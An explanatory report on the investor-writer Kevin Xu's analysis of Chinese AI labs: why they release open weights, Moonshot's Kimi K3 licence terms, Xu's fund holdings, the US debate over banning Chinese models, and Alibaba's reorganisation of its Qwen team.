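# Kevin Xu on Alibaba's Qwen models and other Chinese AI labs

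## Kevin Xu, his newsletter and the labs he follows

Kevin Xu is a US-based investor and former GitHub executive who writes Interconnected, a newsletter on technology, business and geopolitics, especially in the United States and China. Much of his recent writing concerns the Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Most of these companies let anyone download their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their best models for download. Xu has tried to explain why the Chinese labs release their models this way, which of them are likely to stop, and how they compare with one another and with their American rivals. In March 2026 he wrote of the "death" of Qwen, the model family of the e-commerce group Alibaba.

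### From PingCAP to GitHub to a hedge fund

Xu moved from China to Canada as a child, studied international relations at Brown University and worked on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, then in press jobs at the Commerce Department and the White House. He tells this story in Interconnected's *Re-Introduction*, which also covers his next steps, law school at Stanford with computer science courses on the side and then a job at PingCAP, a Chinese company that develops an open-source database called TiDB. (Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source code.) His job was to build the team outside China and open foreign markets. In 2021, after a period at OSS Capital, an early-stage investment firm, he joined GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, and led its international expansion. By September 2024 he had left to run his own fund, Interconnected Capital.

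The newsletter began in February 2020, and its third post, that March, was about Alibaba Cloud, the division that later housed Qwen. By December 2024 it had more than 10,000 subscribers, including at least seven national governments, according to Interconnected's *Self Re-Introduction* (2024). Some posts are free, and the rest require a subscription that costs $100 a year. The paid posts, marked with a dollar sign in Interconnected's *Archive*, include both March 2026 posts on Alibaba and a November 2025 post on Kimi, the model family of the startup Moonshot. Most readers therefore know his verdict on Qwen from the posts' titles and from what he has written elsewhere.

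Several people in technology and finance are named Kevin Xu. The one in this report signs his investor letters "Kevin S. Xu" and posts as @kevinsxu. The same handle appears on his Opensource.com author profile, *Kevin Xu*, which covers his years at PingCAP and OSS Capital. A ChinaFile biography links the same man to the fund, the newsletter, GitHub and the Obama administration. His newsletter is separate from the similarly named Interconnects, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, though the two men have written together.

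This background is unusual for someone judging AI labs, and useful. At PingCAP, Xu worked to persuade foreign developers to adopt free technology from a Chinese company, as Qwen's and Kimi's overseas teams do now. It also makes him partial to open source. In an early 2025 interview for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, he said open source rests on the assumption that code has very little value in isolation, so a company loses little by sharing it. That assumption is reasonable for a database but less obviously true of a model whose training has used up a large share of a company's chips and cash, and readers may want to watch for places where Xu carries it over. He states his preference openly. In June 2026 he published a post titled "Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake", and a month later he told his investors that he would "vocally advocate" for a market with many open models.

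Xu says his years in campaigns and media can make his writing sound "pointed and aggressive", so his tone also needs some discounting, for example when he declares a model family dead.

### Weights, licences and distillation

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer.

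A developer can keep that file on its own servers and sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send text and get text back, usually paying by the token (a word or a piece of one). Or it can publish the file. A model is "open-weight" when users can download and customise its parameters, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) puts it. Xu usually writes "open source" for this, but while source code lets someone rebuild a program, weights let someone run a model and train it further but not make it again from scratch, because the developer has normally kept the training data.

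A licence sets out what people who download the weights may do with them. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost anything, including free commercial use. Others add conditions, such as requiring cloud companies that sell access to the model to share their revenue. One example of reuse is Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, reports that Cursor did not disclose this until users worked it out, after which a co-founder conceded the omission was a mistake.

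Distillation is a different way of building on someone else's model. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it works even with closed models. Many companies forbid customers to do this in their terms of service, and distilling in breach of those terms has come to be called "adversarial distillation". Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the word "distillation" alone doesn't imply anything improper.

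### Who owns the labs

Xu sorts the Chinese developers into in-house labs, which belong to large technology companies with other income, and independent labs, whose main business is their models. The six below come up most often in his comparisons.

| Company | Models | Owner or main backers | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Public shareholders | New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Seed, Doubao | Private company, owner of TikTok | None |
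| Moonshot | Kimi | Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital, HSG; from May 2026 also Meituan, China Mobile and CPE | Filed confidentially in Hong Kong |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Public shareholders | Hong Kong, as Knowledge Atlas |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Public shareholders | Hong Kong |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund | None |

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two independent labs with listed shares, have had to publish their accounts, which show large losses. Gordon reports that MiniMax had an adjusted net loss of $250 million on revenue of $79 million in 2025. Z.ai lost about $680 million on revenue of about $105 million, yet by April 2026 its shares had risen more than 570% from their offer price. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund their models with money from shopping and advertising, although Alibaba's net income fell 66% in 2025, partly because of its spending on data centres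 and equipment.

Three of Moonshot's shareholders, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, are also its competitors because they develop their own language models. Microsoft, which owns Xu's old employer GitHub, took part in Moonshot's $1 billion round in early 2024. The Wire China, citing the *Financial Times*, put Alibaba's investment at $800 million, but the size of the stake is not public. The investment means Alibaba can benefit from the success of Moonshot's Kimi, even though Kimi competes with Qwen. The stake has probably become valuable. The data company PitchBook valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion in 2025. A year later, investors were valuing it at $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

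Moonshot's prospectus should eventually settle who owns how much of the company. The Information reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot first had to dismantle the overseas holding company at the top of its corporate structure because of new demands from Chinese regulators. In *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, Kitson (2026) gives the latest reported target for the listing as the first quarter of 2027.

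Xu usually cites ByteDance as the exception to Chinese labs' practice of releasing open models. In his July 2026 investor letter, he called it the one Chinese company that consistently releases closed models. ByteDance has still done well, with 100 million daily users on its Doubao app over the 2026 Chinese New Year holiday.

DeepSeek is the company Xu most often compares other labs with. In the ChinaTalk interview he described it as closer to a university laboratory than a business, with a hedge fund to pay for research, its own data centre and no pressure to sell anything. Moonshot, Alibaba and the others have to answer to investors or work within a parent company's budget, and Xu advised against reading a larger pattern into what DeepSeek had done. He made the same point a year later, in a January 2026 post titled "No Business Model: DeepSeek's Enduring Advantage". By September 2026 DeepSeek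 had a reported valuation of about $74 billion, more than Moonshot's, and it is unclear how long a company worth that much can go without a business model.

### Holdings in the companies he covers

Xu has owned shares in one of the companies he writes about. His fund's letters give a rough idea of when he held them, because they list the fund's positions at the end of each period, though not their sizes.

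Xu's *2024 Annual Letter* did not list Alibaba among his positions of 1 January 2025. Interconnected Capital's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) listed it as one of five on 1 July 2025. In that letter Xu called Alibaba "misunderstood" and argued that its long investment in cloud computing and open source was perhaps finally letting it become a leader in AI, "starting with its Qwen model series". Interconnected Capital's *2025 Annual Letter* shows that he had sold the shares by 31 December 2025. The letter in between, Xu's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025), went only to paying subscribers.

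Xu praised Qwen most warmly while his fund stood to gain from a higher Alibaba share price. Through Alibaba, the fund also had a small indirect interest in Moonshot. One of his main essays on the subject, "China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI", appeared on 25 June 2025, six days before the date on which the fund reported the holding. These interests don't make the essay wrong, and Xu disclosed the position within a month, but someone who read only the essay would not have known about it.

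Xu's harsher judgement of March 2026 seems less likely to reflect a financial interest. Alibaba was absent from the list at the end of December and on 31 March, according to Interconnected Capital's *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026). The fund bought put options that quarter, which pay out when a share falls, but Xu wrote that he used them to protect his three largest holdings, Nebius, Intel and Ciena. Nothing on record suggests that he profited from bad news about Qwen, though quarter-end lists can miss trades opened and closed within the quarter, and Xu may have wanted to see his decision to sell Alibaba vindicated.

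The most recent list, for 30 June 2026, contains no AI lab. In the accompanying letter, Interconnected Capital's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), Xu said that he avoids investing in models because that layer of the industry is the "most dynamic and confusing". He invests instead in the infrastructure that models run on. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, appears on all five of these lists. Such a company gains when businesses run open models on rented hardware, but it also gains when closed labs rent capacity, so the holding gives Xu only a loose financial interest in open models. Xu also reviews his own forecasts, and in February 2026 he judged that he had been right about one of the three areas of opportunity he had named for 2025.

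### Nine days in China

Most of Xu's writing about the labs starts from public material, such as company filings, model releases and technical papers. His early account of DeepSeek, for example, came from reading the paper on its V3 model. He also tries products himself, and in March 2025 he compared how Manus, Gemini and GPT did as junior stock analysts.

From 26 April to 4 May 2026, Xu visited four Chinese cities with a group of AI writers and researchers from the United States and Britain, and talked to people at most of the important labs. His report in Interconnected names eleven organisations where he personally spent time, including Alibaba Cloud, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Seed. Some meetings took place in grand conference rooms, others over Domino's pizza or in hotel lobbies. Xu estimates that the group reached "roughly 85%" of the leading labs, but does not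 say how he counted. His eleven include a university institute and leave out Tencent and Baidu, so the figure is best taken to mean nearly all the labs he considers important.

Another traveller on Xu's tour of the labs writes in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the group generally met just a few people at each company, that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression, and that the formal meetings were no place for sensitive questions. *The Beijing News* quoted an anonymous participant on the Chinese side, who called the tour a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Xu admits that he and his companions, out of politeness, did not press their hosts about smuggled chips.

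The larger difficulty is that Xu chose not to attribute what he heard. Because so many of the conversations were private, he presents his findings as "composite observations", and a typical sentence in the report begins with "some labs" or "one researcher". This protects his sources and probably got him franker answers, but readers cannot link most of the observations to a company, sometimes where it would matter most. For instance, he writes that the labs most devoted to open models sit inside large conglomerates with plenty of other income. That description fits Alibaba Cloud, but it also fits the labs at Xiaomi and Ant Group, both of which he also visited, so the passage does not show whether Alibaba's own researchers still believed in openness that spring. The trip also cannot have informed his verdict on Qwen, which he had published more than five weeks before he landed.

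The labs Xu leaves unnamed can sometimes be guessed. He describes a type of lab with a "Chinese" corporate personality, recognisable by the showroom just past the reception desk, and a few paragraphs later mentions Z.ai's showroom next to its reception desk. Some of the other travellers' accounts also help because they name the labs. Xu reports that researchers at several labs defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the point when AI can replace them, and China Chatbot attributes nearly the same definition to a technician at Moonshot, though both writers may be reporting the same remark.

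## Why Chinese labs release open weights, and where they stop

Xu gave most of his explanation in June 2025, in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. At the time, the three best open models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all Chinese, while nearly all the leading American labs kept their weights private. He drew on a podcast interview with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks. Xu added a commercial reason in March 2026. Some of his premises explain why a company would give its model away, while others explain only why China gains when many companies do.

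### Labs that started behind

When ChatGPT appeared, most Chinese labs were behind their American rivals, by their own admission. Xu argues that openness suits a company in that position. A free model that is nearly as good as the leader's limits what the leader can charge, and outside developers who adopt it help improve it. He thinks Meta, which was also behind, released its Llama models for the same reason.

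Xu's best example is Moonshot, whose first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the weights of later ones, as he and Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, recount in a July 2026 post on Interconnected. But if labs open their models because they are behind, they should have less reason to do so as they catch up. By mid-2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was scoring close to the best closed American models on benchmarks, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, and some Chinese labs had begun to hold back their largest models.

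### Universities and shared components

Xu thinks Chinese labs have picked up academics' habit of sharing their work by default because they are so close to the universities. Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng studied, requires researchers who want to advance to spend time in companies it has invested in. Xu found more evidence on his 2026 tour, which he described in Interconnected. Many of the researchers he met were PhD students on internships of a year or two, with full access to the labs' data and chips. Their universities had too little computing power for their ideas, and the labs let them publish. Moonshot and Tsinghua University, for instance, co-wrote a paper on a way of serving models.

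This explains why labs publish papers better than it explains why they release weights. A lab can let a student publish a method without releasing the model, and ByteDance, which presumably hires from the same universities, keeps its model closed.

Xu takes from Stoica the argument that open labs duplicate less work. Labs that publish their "artifacts", Stoica's term for reusable pieces of technology such as a set of weights or a program that speeds up training, can build on one another's, while closed labs each solve the same problems alone. Xu cites an estimate by the investment firm Coatue that six American companies would spend $365 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and he suspects that a good part of that spending was redundant. He offers no calculation to support this, and companies also build data centres to serve customers.

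Xu concedes that Chinese labs duplicate plenty of work too. By July 2026, Meituan, DeepSeek and Moonshot had each trained a model of at least 1.6 trillion parameters, and MiniMax was developing one of 2.7 trillion. Openness lets the labs share methods, which is very useful when chips are scarce, but each company still pays for its own training.

The bigger problem with this premise is that a lab can use other labs' work without publishing its own. ByteDance's engineers can study DeepSeek's weights and tools as freely as anyone. Sharing may well help China's labs advance as a group, but that doesn't give any one of them a reason to keep contributing. Xu heard a more direct reason from the head of one lab, who wanted open releases because they kept his researchers honest by letting outsiders check whether a model was as good as they said.

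### Foreign users

Xu gives the commercial reasons in his long history of Chinese open source, published on Interconnected in March 2026. Growth in China is slow, with an official projection of 4.5–5% for the year, the lowest since 1991. Abroad, Chinese companies have to overcome what Xu calls the "toxicity" of China as a label. An open model lets foreign developers try the technology without paying or signing anything, and judge it on performance. The lab gives up some early revenue and hopes to earn a reputation.

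The way the labs release their models fits this well. After Moonshot launched Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its founder Yang Zhilin and members of his team answered questions in English on Reddit. Z.ai has held similar sessions for new versions of GLM, which it publishes under the MIT licence. Reddit is blocked in China, so both companies were mainly addressing foreigners.

Moonshot and MiniMax also sell hosted versions of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, alongside their free models. OpenClaw is free but hard to set up, and when it became popular in early 2026, the two companies were among the first to offer it ready-made on their own platforms. Amazon's cloud division and the database company MongoDB had made money from open software in much the same way. But OpenClaw was someone else's project, and a lab with closed models could have hosted it just as easily.

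ByteDance keeps its models closed, yet researchers at other labs told Xu they feared its Seed team more than any other competitor. The exception is consistent with Xu's premise, because ByteDance was already global through TikTok and has less need to introduce itself.

According to its 2025 accounts, MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue outside China, so a Chinese lab can sell mainly to foreign customers. It is less clear whether open weights attracted those customers, because MiniMax also sells consumer apps, whose users have little reason to care about weights.

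American companies have adopted the models. Xu (2025), in *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, named Cursor, Airbnb and the automation company UiPath as users, and said many startups had told him they were users too, but in private because they feared being drawn into the US-China rivalry. Two US House committees have since obtained details from some of the companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

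Openness had won the labs the kind of foreign user Xu describes, but neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Xu allows for this when he says that labs trade early income for goodwill, but they can only do so while somebody is willing to fund their losses.

### Did the state lead or follow?

Xu begins his history in 2008, when Alibaba, then Asia's largest database customer, set out to save money by replacing its IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage with open-source software and cheap hardware. The change took five years. In 2014 volunteers founded Kaiyuanshe, a society that taught Chinese developers how open-source communities work, and around the same time startups such as PingCAP, Xu's later employer, began writing open software for the rest of the world. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the company published its own operating systems, a database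 and an AI framework to survive. Xu concludes that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community, not the other way around." The government took a serious interest only in 2021, when the industry ministry's planning document mentioned open source 27 times. The *Made in China 2025* plan, from 2015, had not mentioned it.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief that Webster co-wrote, gives the state more credit. It finds that government support for open-weight models "played a substantial role" in their success, though it was not the only cause. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's chronology is mostly about software. Nearly all the models he is trying to explain came after 2021, and Moonshot was founded only in 2023, so these labs developed under a government that already favoured open source. Xu's own June 2025 essay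 also describes a "top-down push" behind the universities' work with industry, and an investment market in which funds with corporate or government backers had replaced ordinary venture capital.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party go much further. Their joint report of 20 November 2026 calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They point out that the State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the labs bear their losses. This is good evidence that the Chinese government wants open models and helps pay for them, but weaker evidence that it decides what each lab releases. ByteDance has stayed closed without any obvious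 penalty, and Xu found on his tour that labs' choices depended on their finances.

Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the government could also withdraw its support. In July 2026 Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, while the hosts of the Trivium China Podcast were discussing possible Chinese restrictions on sending models abroad.

### The one-trillion-parameter line

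On his tour in spring 2026, Xu found the labs splitting over which models to release, with the line forming at one trillion parameters.

Some labs told Xu that opening a trillion-parameter model was a waste, because people typically download open models to run on their own machines and nobody can do that with a model so large. They preferred to keep such a model on their own servers and charge for access. Other labs were almost religious about openness and saw a trillion parameters as an entry requirement. These labs belonged to conglomerates and could afford it.

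The technical point is mostly right. A one-trillion-parameter model stored as compactly as Moonshot's Kimi K3 fills about 560 gigabytes, and hardly any desktop computer has that much memory. (Xu did try Kimi K2 Thinking, which is about that size, on his own machine, presumably in a heavily compressed form.) But cloud companies also want the weights, and they have the memory. The design of these models also makes them cheaper to run than their size suggests. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, for instance, that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time. A host has to keep the whole model in memory but does only a fraction of the arithmetic for each piece of text.

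Xu's financial explanation fits some releases but not others. It fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, both open models with 1.6 trillion parameters, since DeepSeek has a hedge fund behind it and Meituan has a delivery business. Tencent, another conglomerate, loosened its terms for Hy3 by replacing a restrictive licence with Apache 2.0 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#23)*), although that model is well below the line. But Alibaba is also a conglomerate, and it has kept its most advanced Qwen model on its own cloud. Moonshot, which has no other business to support it, released the largest open model of all.

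### Kimi K3 and the $20 million clause

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 27 July it released the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, as promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access that day through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

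So Moonshot had a reason to open a giant model, because it couldn't serve all its customers and other companies could. Neither of Xu's two camps had given him that reason. The weights of K3 are free to download, but the licence lets Moonshot ask for a share of what large hosts earn.

The full terms are on the model's page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Anyone may use, modify and sell the model without charge, with two conditions for larger companies:

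- A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose, if it and its affiliates have together taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

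Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to companies that use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. The naming rule dates back to Kimi K2 in July 2025, but the agreement for hosts is new.

Xu and Webster call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The clause covers "any commercial purpose", not just reselling K3 as they describe it, so a large cloud company would need Moonshot's agreement even to build K3 into its own product. A bank or retailer that doesn't sell model access could do so freely. A small host can still sell access to K3 without permission, so Brand and Lambert's description of the licence as "noncommercial" is too strong.

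Xu and Webster write that American firms were already agreeing to Moonshot's terms. Databricks, which Stoica co-founded, offers Kimi models to its customers but forbids them to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with Kimi. This rule is much like the ones closed labs impose, and it seems to conflict with Stoica's case for shared artifacts.

Xu and Webster are more concerned with what the contracts mean in American law. Until K3, a host in the United States could download a Chinese model and sell access without dealing with its developer. They cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. They see contracts as easier to regulate, writing that "with revenue comes regulability." The Commerce Department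 has a little-used power to block "transactions" with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and if the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, paying the company would plainly count as doing business with it. They take no position in the post on whether the government should use these powers.

Moonshot has kept releasing weights since then. It announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Moonshot's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a licence named after the model, not MIT or Apache 2.0. Size alone had not stopped Moonshot from releasing an open model. At least for Moonshot, the question by late 2026 was what to charge large companies for using one.

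### The argument over a ban

Before K3 appeared, Nathan Lambert and Xu argued against American restrictions on open models in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They wrote it as an op-ed for a general audience and published it themselves in June 2026 after the media outlets they approached turned it down. They argue that open source has served education, innovation and competition for decades, and that AI does not change this. They say startups use open models because they cannot afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices. In their view, a ban would hurt those startups and push other countries towards Chinese models, and the United States would do better to support open models at home.

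One of Lambert and Xu's two claims about security is that a company running an open model on its own servers sends no data to the developer. The House committees largely agree, accepting that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

The op-ed's other claim, that openness makes models safer because more people can examine them, is weaker. It quotes a programmers' saying about source code, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but nobody can read trillions of parameters the way people read code. The committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related objection in July 2026 in response to an industry letter defending open models, which was led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Caixin Global (2026), Amodei agreed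 with much of the letter but denied that open weights inherently make security easier. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

The strongest argument against Lambert and Xu is that nobody can take back a dangerous model once its weights are public. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American frontier developer found Z.ai's newest open model able to build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions that autumn used a Chinese hacking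 tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Lambert and Xu had conceded in June that open models near the frontier were worth monitoring, but by September that was no longer an adequate answer.

Chinese models vary in risk. The Decoder reports that a British test found K3 far behind frontier models at hacking. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

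Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little about this danger anyway, because attackers would ignore the ban. It would do more to reduce dependence, the committees' other main worry. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, and the committees compare this to the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. The comparison is imperfect because Airbnb's copy of Qwen will keep working whatever Alibaba does, so Airbnb depends on Alibaba only for future versions. But the committees are right that companies adapt and rename open models, which makes them harder to trace than network equipment.

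The two chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. This is narrower than the ban Lambert and Xu feared. The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open models, as the op-ed asked. Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

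Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, regardless of origin, for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. This would address dangerous abilities more directly than a rule based on nationality, but criminals could still download the weights of a model that failed the tests as soon as a lab in Beijing published them.

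## Alibaba's Qwen and the claim that it is "dead"

Xu had praised Qwen for more than a year before he called it dead. By his account, a team of only about 100 people had built the largest model family of any frontier lab and turned a made-up, half-Chinese word into a famous brand. Qwen began as a side project alongside Tongyi Qianwen, a closed Alibaba model, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026). By January 2026 Alibaba had released nearly 400 open Qwen models, many under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and outsiders had made more than 180,000 modified versions.

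In June 2025 Xu described on Interconnected how hard the team could work. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January that year. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, later told a conference in Paris that the company's AI staff cancelled their Lunar New Year travel and slept on the office floor until they had a competitor ready. They released Qwen 2.5 Max on 28 January, the eve of the holiday.

That model was closed. Max is Alibaba's top tier, and 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reported that the company first published the weights of a Max model in August 2026. So even when Xu admired Qwen most, Alibaba was giving away most of its Qwen models but charging for access to the best ones.

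### The censorship test

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Chinese models could not be trusted because they were censored. Xu tested this claim on DeepSeek and Qwen, the two leading families of open Chinese models, and published the results on Interconnected. He ran each on his laptop, on its maker's own chat service, and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France. Each time he asked whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping was a good president.

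| Where the model ran | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's laptop (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V2) | Answered both | Answered both |
| The maker's chat service | Answered on 1989; error message on Xi | Refused both |
| Nebius | Answered both | Refused on 1989; answered on Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency |

Xu concluded that the models contained as much knowledge as Western ones and that the censorship happened in the cloud. He therefore thought a Western company should download the weights and run them itself, or rent space from a host such as Nebius. The Chinese cloud company that built the model would then gain very little.

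DeepSeek's refusal on Nebius does not fit this explanation. A European host has no obvious reason to enforce Chinese rules, so unless Nebius had added its own filter, some of the censorship was probably in the weights. Xu spent less than an hour on the test and said it was not systematic. *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (Reddy, 2026) reports a clearer result with Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Z.ai's own site blocked two political questions and answered a third with state messaging, while hosts outside China returned detailed answers to all three. Reddy ran each question only once, so this is modest support for the explanation.

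Xu's fund owned Nebius shares at the start of that month, so he was recommending a company he had invested in. His commercial point still holds, wherever exactly the censorship is, because it requires only that foreign companies prefer to run Chinese models somewhere else, as Airbnb does with Qwen.

Xu wrote the post fourteen months before Alibaba reorganised the Qwen team, and any link between the two is an inference, though a natural one. If foreign companies run Qwen on American or European servers, a billion downloads can make Alibaba famous without bringing it much cloud revenue, and a chief executive with a revenue target might well question their value. In March 2026, Recode China AI similarly suspected that the team may have previously measured its success by downloads and derivative models, and that management now wanted help selling to businesses and consumers. The inference is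 weaker inside China, where customers cannot escape censorship by choosing a different cloud.

### Lin's resignation and the Token Hub

Junyang Lin, the 32-year-old technical lead of Qwen, resigned on 3 March 2026, a day after Alibaba released a well-received set of small Qwen3.5 models. He announced it on X shortly after midnight in Beijing: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, the head of post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant), left too. Many young researchers resigned the same day, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the programmer Simon Willison translated. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) feared that Qwen3.5 would be the team's last work.

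Nobody has confirmed why Lin left, but Recode China AI gathered several likely reasons from Chinese media. Alibaba was splitting a team that had built models from start to finish into separate groups for pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work, which would have left Lin in charge of less. It had also hired Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, to lead part of the work. Computing power was short, and Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai were challenging Qwen on benchmarks. At an emergency meeting on 4 March, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, apologised for communicating poorly about the shortage and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority.

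Xu (2026) published his first reading, *Alibaba's AI Drama*, the same day. He argued that Alibaba was trying to repeat Google's success with Gemini. When he first wrote about Alibaba Cloud in 2020, its business was comparable to Google's. Since then Google's cloud had grown quickly thanks to AI, by 48% in the past year, while Alibaba's had become "a shadow of its former self". His detailed comparison is only available to paying subscribers, but Zhou's hiring fits his argument. So does the fact that, for a few months, Alibaba kept its larger models closed while releasing smaller ones that anyone could download, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma.

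On 16 March Alibaba took the reorganisation further by gathering several AI teams into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu's direct leadership, and a day later it launched Wukong, an AI agent for businesses, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 19 March Wu told investors that Alibaba aimed to pass $100 billion in "combined cloud and AI external revenue" within five years, according to the call transcript published by VectorShift. External revenue comes from outside customers, not Alibaba's own businesses. Alibaba Cloud's external revenue had just passed 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, in the first eleven months of its financial year, so the target would require roughly a sixfold increase.

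Xu attributed this target to the Token Hub alone and counted T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, as part of the new group. Wu, however, listed five units: the Tongyi lab, which develops the models; the business that sells access to them; and units for the Qwen app, Wukong and AI innovation. He placed chips and cloud computing in a separate infrastructure layer. The separation matters because Alibaba can also earn cloud revenue by renting computers to people who run free models.

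### The case for calling Qwen dead

On the evening of the earnings call, Xu (2026) wrote in *"Death" of Qwen and the "Hundred Claws War"* that "Qwen, as we know it, is dead." Two weeks earlier, he had expected Alibaba to keep its commitment to open models for at least another quarter or two before closing future ones. He now thought this change was already happening. He wrote that the brand would survive, but that Alibaba had decided to end Qwen as the leading series of open models.

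Kevin Xu's evidence was that Alibaba's executives named no plan for open source on the call. Only the finance chief, Toby Xu, used the term, when he mentioned that Qwen had passed a billion downloads, and to Kevin Xu this sounded like an obituary. The transcript confirms what was said and left out. But executives use earnings calls to talk about money, and Kevin Xu did not show that they had said more about openness on earlier calls. Wu's silence also turned out to predict little. Alibaba released two new open models the month before the May call, yet Wu's remarks on that call, published by Alibaba Cloud (2026), set out revenue targets for model services and again left out open source.

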